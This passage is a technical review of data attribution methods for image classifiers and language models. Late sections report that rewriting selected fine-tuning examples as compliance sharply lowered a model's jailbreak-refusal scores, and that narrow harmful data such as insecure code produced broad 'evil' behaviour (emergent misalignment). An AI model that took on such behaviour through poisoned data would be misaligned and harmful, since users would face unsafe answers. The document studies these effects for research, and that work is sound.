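*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* tested such settings on a small MNIST network, a ResNet-9 for two CIFAR-10 classes and the language model GPT-2. For one version of the influence function, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between tasks. On MNIST, scores were most accurate when computed from the network after five passes through the data, but the same choice did poorly for the ResNet-9. For some methods, scores from a later version of the network were worse than those from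 an earlier one, and nobody has explained why.

The study explains why TRAK's LDS fell when Park and colleagues used larger projections. A larger projection keeps more directions with almost no curvature, where small errors get multiplied by very large numbers. TRAK has no damping by default to limit this. With suitable damping, larger projections gave a higher LDS.

The best λ depends on how the analyst evaluates the scores. The LDS is high when the scores rank random subsets correctly, whatever the size of the scores. In the example above, λ = 1 shrinks one direction's contribution by 20% and the other's by 80%. This shrinkage might improve the ranking by suppressing noise, but it would also make a decisive set look much larger than it is. The best λ also depends on the target and on the size of the subsets, since both affect how much the output changes when an example is included. A λ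 tuned on random halves may therefore be wrong for predicting the effect of deleting 40 images.

Tuning λ on the LDS normally requires hundreds of retrained networks. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* avoids this with an indicator that needs only the trained network. Let sⱼ be the curvature in direction j, and gⱼ the target's gradient in that direction. Then

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \sum_j \frac{s_j\,g_j^2}{(s_j+\lambda)^k}.$$

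The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the multipliers 1/(sⱼ + λ) are nearly equal in the directions that matter for the target, and low when a few directions with little curvature dominate. For example, suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.001 and squared gradients of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

| λ | Multiplier, first direction | Multiplier, second direction | ξ |
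|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 91 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.95 |

The procedure is to calculate ξ for several values of λ, average it over a sample of targets, and choose the λ whose average is closest to 0.5. Here that λ is 0.03.

Theory only partly justifies this. The study proves that raising λ improves a version of the LDS as long as ξ is below another quantity, but calculating that quantity requires retraining, so the study uses 0.5 instead because it worked in experiments. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ rises steeply in that range. Across six combinations of model, data and projection, including a transformer that generates music, the chosen λ usually gave a good LDS, often near the best possible. Choosing λ this way also worked for TRAK. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently.

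The indicator only gives a starting value for the damping λ. Recomputing the scores with λ ten times higher and ten times lower shows whether the list depends on that value. If an example stays near the top at all three values, its high rank is not due to the choice of λ.

### Changing the architecture

Changing the architecture is a stricter test, but the result is harder to interpret. If a ResNet and a vision transformer produce different lists, one list may be wrong, or the two networks may depend on different images. To find out, one can remove the images on the ResNet's list from the training set and retrain the transformer. If the transformer's prediction also flips, those images matter to both networks, even if the transformer's own list is different. If it doesn't flip, the list may still be correct for the ResNet, and the explanation should name the architecture it applies to.

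### When someone wants a high score

The checks so far assume that nobody is trying to influence the ranking. That assumption fails when scores determine payment, as they might for hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging their data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one dishonest participant out of ten can raise its score by adding synthetic images to its local training data.

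They chose the participant that ranked last when everyone was honest. In all nine combinations of three image datasets and three architectures, it rose to between second and seventh place. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Rank when honest | Rank after manipulation | Model accuracy when honest | Accuracy after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
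| FashionMNIST | 10 | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| SVHN | 10 | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |

Some honest participants lost some of their credit. Across the nine combinations, changes in the model's accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 7.1, so Gao and colleagues' description of accuracy as preserved is only roughly true. A standard filter for unusual contributions almost never caught the dishonest participant and did worse than picking someone at random.

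These experiments scored participants rather than single training examples, so they don't show how easily someone could push one photograph up a list. They do show that a participant can rank highly without contributing honestly. New seeds wouldn't expose the manipulation if it raised the score in every run. Retraining without the participant's data might not expose it either, because retraining measures only the data's effect on the model, and the synthetic images may help the model. Someone who pays for data by its score therefore also needs to check where the highest-scoring data came from.

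### Retraining against a random control

The last check needs at least three groups of networks, all trained with seeds that were not used to choose the examples. One group trains on the full data, another without the chosen examples, and a third without an equal number of random ones. The random examples should come from the same class as the chosen ones, because the examples chosen for a photograph of a plane may be mostly planes, and removing any planes could lower the margin. Each network in the third group should have a different random set removed, so that the comparison does not depend on one draw.

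Suppose the list has 40 images, each group has 25 networks, and the standard deviation is again 0.9. The results might look like this:

| Training set | Average margin | Expected share of networks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 13% |
| Without 40 random images of the same class | 0.90 | 16% |
| Without the 40 chosen images | −0.40 | 67% |

Deleting the chosen images lowers the margin by 1.30 more than deleting the random ones. That difference is about five standard errors, so the choice of images clearly matters. Whether the prediction flips on average is less certain, because the average margin of −0.40 is only 2.2 standard errors below zero. In the toy example, deleting a and b leaves a margin of −0.05, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 1,250 networks. Deleting a few more examples is usually better than training a thousand more networks, and Ilyas and colleagues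 in effect deleted more by adding 20% to each set.

Deleting random images is an easy control to beat. A stricter one is to delete the images most similar to the target according to the network's last hidden layer. If that lowers the margin as much as deleting the identified examples does, the attribution method has done no better than a simple similarity search.

### Different lists with the same effect

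A list can fail the overlap check and still pass the retraining check. Suppose 400 similar photographs of planes each add 0.01 to a target's margin of 1.50, and no other images affect it. Deleting any 151 of them flips the prediction. Because their true influences are equal, noise alone determines which ones rank highest. Two lists of 160 would share only about 64 photographs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, yet removing either list lowers the margin to −0.10. Removing either list would flip the prediction even if the two had no photographs in common.

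In a case like this, the prediction depends on a group of about 400 photographs rather than on those particular 160, and removing any 40% of the group is enough to change it. The group's total score should be much more stable than the ranking within it. One can find such a group by combining the lists from several runs and looking at what their members have in common.

A method can also produce the same list with every seed without finding the examples that decide the prediction. For example, a method that always picks the images with the brightest sky would be consistent, but removing those images might have no more effect than removing random plane images. The effect of removing a list can also vary from run to run, so it helps to report the share of networks whose prediction flips along with the average margin.

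## Tracing language model outputs to training text

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which choose one label per photograph and take minutes to retrain. A language model writes its output one token at a time. The log-probability of an output y, given a prompt x, is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Attribution methods for language models usually use this sum, or its average per token, instead of the margin. The score then covers the whole output, even when only part of it is of interest. Suppose a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with a nine-token sentence that includes the token "1889". If deleting a training text lowers the log-probability of "1889" by 0.10 and that of each other token by 0.02, the total effect is 0.26, of which 0.16 comes from tokens other than the date.

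A flip is also harder to define. For a short answer, one can compare its log-probability with that of the most likely alternative. A long answer can change its wording completely and still mean the same thing, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

Repetition in the training text makes an individual example's score harder to interpret. The date the Eiffel Tower was built may appear in thousands of places on the web, in many languages, and deleting one leaves all the others. In the earlier calculation with ten near-duplicates, each copy scored almost zero although the group had a large effect. Software can find exact copies and treat them as one example, but paraphrases are harder to group.

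Pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat just to check a list of 50 documents. Researchers instead pretrain small models or repeat only the fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning experiments cannot show how the pretraining text affected the model.

### An early measurement of concentration

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the EK-FAC approximation to estimate influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the outputs they tested, the most influential 1% of the training sequences they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence.

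That is concentrated, but the top 1% of a ten-million-sequence scan is still 100,000 sequences, far more than a handful. If the scores followed a bell curve around zero, the top 1% would hold about 7% of the positive total. The low end of the range is less than twice that share, and the high end is much further above it. These figures describe estimated scores, and Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the large models without the top sequences.

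### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

High scores often go to passages that merely share words with the output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier studies in which this happened. In one of them, plain keyword search found the source of a fact at least as well as influence-based methods did. But a passage that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from.

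Park and colleagues tested the difference with FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues built in 2022. It contains short abstracts, each labelled with the facts it states, and queries about single facts. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, to fill in missing words in the abstracts. They kept only the queries that the model answered correctly after fine-tuning but not before. An attribution method has to rank the abstracts for each query, and the top-ranked abstract should ideally state the fact.

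The benchmark measures this with the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked abstract that states the fact is in first place, 0.5 if it is in second, and 0.1 if it is in tenth. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over the queries.

To apply TRAK, Park and colleagues treated each missing token as a classification problem with one class per word in the vocabulary, and summed the log-odds of the correct tokens. They compared it with TracIn and with BM25, a standard keyword search formula. Then they removed abstracts from the training set, fine-tuned again, and measured how far accuracy fell on 50 queries that the original model had answered correctly. The last column gives the drops reported in the paper's text, averaged over eight models.

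| Abstracts chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Drop in accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| TracIn | 0.09 | not tested |
| The benchmark's labels (every abstract stating the fact) | – | 12% |

Keyword search was much better at finding abstracts that state the fact, yet removing the abstracts TRAK chose hurt the model about three times as much. Most surprisingly, the last row shows that the model still answered most of the queries correctly after every abstract labelled as stating the fact was removed.

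Park and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some labels may be wrong or missing. The model may combine facts, such as "the largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", to answer a question that neither answers alone. It may also learn a pattern of wording, such as the one that links Bulgaria to "Bulgarian", and apply it to Korea. Finally, the model may already have learned many of these facts in pretraining, even if it answered wrongly before fine-tuning, and learned from the abstracts mainly how to fill in the blanks.

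The experiment removed text for a group of queries at once, so it does not show how few abstracts any one answer depends on. It does show that a good search engine can be poor at finding the text that caused an answer. Park and colleagues found a similar result for CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 for removing the 400 most similar pairs.

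### Replacing retrained models with learned shifts

*STRIDE* (June 2026) tries to bring the subset approach behind datamodels to pretraining, without training a new model for each subset. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training example at random to 10 of 1,000 subsets, so that each subset contains about 1% of the data.
2. Freeze the trained model. For each subset, learn a small shift in the model's logits that makes it better at predicting the text in that subset.
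3. Apply each of the 1,000 shifts to the target and record how much the loss on it falls.
4. Use the lasso to look for a few training examples whose memberships explain the 1,000 recorded changes.

If the model learned from one document that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1889, the ten shifts learned from subsets containing that document should help most in predicting "1889". The lasso can then identify the document, because almost no other example belongs to the same ten subsets.

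In the second step, let h be the activations in one of the model's late layers and o its usual logits. The shifted logits for subset k are

$$\tilde o_k = o + B(h)\,a_k .$$

B is a small network, shared by all the subsets, that compresses the activations to 32 numbers. Each subset has its own matrix aₖ, which turns those numbers into a change in the logits. Training rewards better predictions on the subset's own text and penalizes changes to predictions on other text. A third term penalizes logit changes whose effects on a target do not add up across training examples.

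The whole procedure took 9.9 hours on one H100 graphics processor for 500 targets and a model with 1.38 billion parameters. The same job would take an estimated 52 hours with LoGRA, which compares compressed gradients, and an estimated 116 hours with AirRep, which learns to compare texts.

The method is fast because it uses learned shifts in place of retraining, and the evaluation has to justify that substitution. The paper's introduction describes the shifts as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but according to its method section, learning them requires no retrained models. A shift is a small adjustment towards the text in a subset, made after the model has learned from all the data, which is different from deleting that text before training. The third training term also builds additivity into the shifts, so their additive behaviour is not evidence that the effects of real training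 examples add up.

### Are 1,000 subsets enough?

The case for using so few subsets is the argument from sparsity described earlier, in which the number of measurements grows roughly as k log N. For n training examples of which k matter, *STRIDE* uses the closely related quantity k log(n/k). With k = 50 and n = 11.4 million, this is

$$50 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{11{,}400{,}000}{50}\right) \approx 617,$$

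which is below the 1,000 subsets that the method uses.

But the theorem establishes only that the required number is proportional to this quantity. If the constant were 2, we would need 1,234 subsets, and 1,000 would be too few. The value of k is also assumed. With k = 500, the quantity itself rises to about 5,000.

The condition in the proof can be checked against the method's settings. For k = 50, any 100 training examples must between them belong to more than 833 different subsets, because otherwise their memberships overlap too much to tell them apart. Each example belongs to 10, so 100 examples have 1,000 memberships, but many of these fall in the same subsets. On average, 100 random examples reach only

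$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 634$$

different subsets. The guarantee therefore does not cover 50 relevant examples with 1,000 subsets. Even for an average group of 100 to meet the condition would take about 2,700 subsets, and the condition applies to every group. The lasso may still find the right examples for many targets, since the proof covers the worst case, but that has to be shown by experiment. The proof also assumes exact additivity and no noise.

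### The size of the recovered sets

For pretraining, the lasso gave a median of 53 to 56 non-zero scores per target at all four model sizes. The penalty largely determines this number, so it is not direct evidence that a prediction depends on about 50 documents. *STRIDE* sets the penalty to 0.8 of a value called λ_max, which normally denotes the lowest penalty that makes every score zero. If the variables were uncorrelated, the lasso would discard everything below 80% of the largest score. The largest score in the toy example is 0.60, so the cutoff would be 0.48. Only example a would keep a non-zero score, of 0.12, although flipping the prediction takes both a and b.

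By a rough estimate, the same rule applied to 1,000 responses of pure noise would also return a few dozen of the 11.4 million examples. The median is also suspiciously steady. It rose only from 54 to 56 between the smallest and largest models, while the training data grew from 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens.

For fine-tuned models, the median number of non-zero scores was between 16,732 and 80,672, about a third of each dataset. These counts are also hard to interpret because a lasso fitted to 1,000 responses always has a solution with at most 1,000 non-zero weights, so one with tens of thousands cannot be the sparsest explanation of the data.

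*STRIDE* also measures concentration directly, as the share of the total absolute score held by the highest-scoring examples. In the pretrained models, the top 10% of examples hold all of it, because only about 50 scores are non-zero. In the fine-tuned models, they hold 80% to 90% on three datasets and 18% on the fourth. The 18% figure conflicts with the paper's own count of non-zero scores, because if only a third are non-zero, the top 10% must hold at least 30%. The scores are also highly concentrated in image classifiers trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. All of these scores come from a lasso, so their concentration, like the zeros in a datamodel, is weak evidence of true sparsity.

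### How well the scores predict retraining

To measure the LDS, *STRIDE* pretrained small language models on 256 random subsets, each with 30% of the data, and used 500 test texts as targets.

| Model size (parameters) | STRIDE | AirRep | LoGRA | Keyword statistics (TF-IDF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
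| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | not completed | 0.114 | 0.089 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size, which is some evidence that the learned shifts capture a real effect of training. But a correlation of 0.167 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between subsets. Seed noise may partly explain the low correlation. With one model per subset and as much noise as Vary and colleagues estimated for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the correlation without noise would be about 0.35, which would account for about 12% of the variation. The scores also varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.131 for the largest model. If they followed a bell curve, about one target in ten would have an LDS below zero.

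Another test compared one training step on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples with one step on random examples. The paper defines lift as the gain in the target's log-probability from the chosen examples minus the gain from the random ones, so a useful method should have positive lift. Ten of the twelve reported values are negative, yet the paper counts them as successes. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign or the chosen text usually helped less than random text.

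TF-IDF, which ranks text by keyword statistics, did nearly as well as STRIDE at choosing training data. For each of 66 tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model on each method's 1,000 top-ranked examples and measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The average was 49.65 for STRIDE, 49.47 for TF-IDF and 42.97 for random examples. Finding helpful training text seems to be easier than predicting the effect of removing it.

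### Finding leaked test questions

In a contamination test, the relevant training text is known. *STRIDE* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on web text mixed with leaked problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, each copied 100 times. The nine contaminated models, which differed in seed and in the number of leaked problems, solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems on average and only 10% to 12% of the others. The test checked whether each leaked problem's own copy in the training data had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores.

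| Method | Models | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | about 1% |
| LoGRA | 9 | 62.1% |
| STRIDE | 7 | 32.6% |
| Either LoGRA or STRIDE | 7 | 74.2% |
| AirRep, top 10 only | 9 | 91.9% |

Adding STRIDE to LoGRA raised recall by 12.1 percentage points, although the two recall figures come from different numbers of models. The two methods evidently find partly different copies.

Counting a copy as found when its score is among the lowest is generous. In one model, LoGRA gave strongly negative scores to copies of 12 of the 45 leaked problems, which would mean that these copies made the model worse at the problems it had memorized. STRIDE's scores in this test are never negative, and its lowest 100 are all zero, so a copy can count as found even though STRIDE gave it no influence.

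AirRep found the most copies because a copied problem matches itself word for word. It found them about equally often whether the model had memorized the problem (89.8%) or not (94.2%), so it detects leaks but gives little information about their effect. Text matching is the better tool for an auditor who only wants to know whether a test question is in the training set.

### Deleting influential examples from fine-tuning data

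If influence scores find the examples that matter, deleting those examples should change the model more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They cite two earlier studies, one from 2025 and one from July 2026, in which removing or reweighting examples chosen by influence had little advantage over doing the same to random ones.

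One experiment examined abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The target was the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions, so the experiment concerns a general behaviour rather than a single prediction. The 64,000 fine-tuning examples were scored with EK-FAC, and the 1,600 most helpful and 1,600 most harmful formed two groups, each 2.5% of the data. The model was then fine-tuned again with one group deleted or its weight doubled, keeping the examples in the same order.

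Neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable during training, often no larger than those of random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Groups of 800 or 3,200 examples and other weights also showed no consistent pattern.

Luo and colleagues also tried replacing only the response in each selected example. For instance, the original response might confidently compare two pieces of music that the question described as possibly unfamiliar. The replacement is a statement that the model cannot give a reliable answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this rewriting.

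| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples | 1,600 most helpful | 1,600 most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In every row, rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. The extra abstentions were mostly on the kinds of question used to compute the scores, but the models also refused some answerable questions they had answered before.

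Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. These are its scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher means safer:

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete | Most helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | Most helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 |
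| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Most helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Most helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the 1,600 examples that supposedly taught refusal did less harm than deleting 1,600 at random, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. These differences are small enough to be noise, which is still a poor result for scores meant to predict the effects of such changes. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, though rewriting random ones as compliance did almost as much damage on WildJailbreak as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals lowered the score from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

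### Why rewriting can work when deletion does not

Rewriting 1,600 examples adds new training data, whereas deleting them only removes old data. Rewriting resembles relabelling in the CIFAR-10 search, which flipped predictions with far fewer images than deletion did. In both cases, the larger effect shows where new training data can change the model most, not that the original examples caused the original behaviour. Luo and colleagues distinguish between these two claims.

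The scores contain some information. Many of the selected examples involve questions without a good answer, and when Luo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples to rewrite in OLMo2-1B, influence functions gave the strongest lasting effects, ahead of TRAK and gradient similarity. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B also share 41.5% of their 1,600 most helpful examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Examples chosen with the smallest model were usually better targets for rewriting than random ones in the other three models too, so scoring only the smallest model could save a lot of computation.

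Widely spread influence would not by itself explain why deletion failed. If the true influences followed a bell curve around zero and the scores were accurate, the top 2.5% of examples would hold about 15% of the positive influence. Deleting them should then weaken the behaviour, while a random deletion would remove helpful and harmful examples equally. So either the scores are inaccurate, or the effects are too small to distinguish from noise, or the remaining 62,400 examples are enough to produce the same behaviour. The last explanation is plausible for refusal, because many training examples contain similarly worded refusals.

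Inaccurate scores probably contribute too. MAGIC's success with Gemma-2B shows that a fine-tuned language model's response to missing data can be predicted. Running MAGIC on the abstention task would help distinguish between the explanations.

### Behaviours that many examples share

A single target sentence is a poor starting point for tracing a behaviour such as flattery or giving harmful advice, because its exact words affect the scores. Kowal and colleagues replace the sentence with a direction in the model's activations. They find a vector v that represents the behaviour, for example by comparing the activations when the model does and does not show it. They then use the influence function to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers v·a, where a is the vector of activations in one layer.

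Dropping parts of the formula gives faster versions. The simplest, called Vector Filter, scores a training example by v·a, where a is the activations for the example's own text. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a text with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0 and one with (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. A text can score highly even if the model would have written something similar anyway, in which case the model would learn little from it. Projection Difference corrects for this by subtracting the score of the model's own response to the same prompt.

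| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Each of their four datasets was half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The removals substantially lowered the rating on every dataset. Concept Influence did best on all four, and the faster versions were often about as good as ordinary influence functions.

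Removing data worked here, unlike in the abstention experiments, probably because the harmful half of each dataset was the main source of the behaviour and differed clearly from the rest, which left few other examples that could produce it. But half of the examples were harmful by design, so these results do not suggest that a few examples decide how the model behaves. A method that can separate thousands of harmful examples from thousands of harmless ones may still be unable to find the 50 texts behind one sentence.
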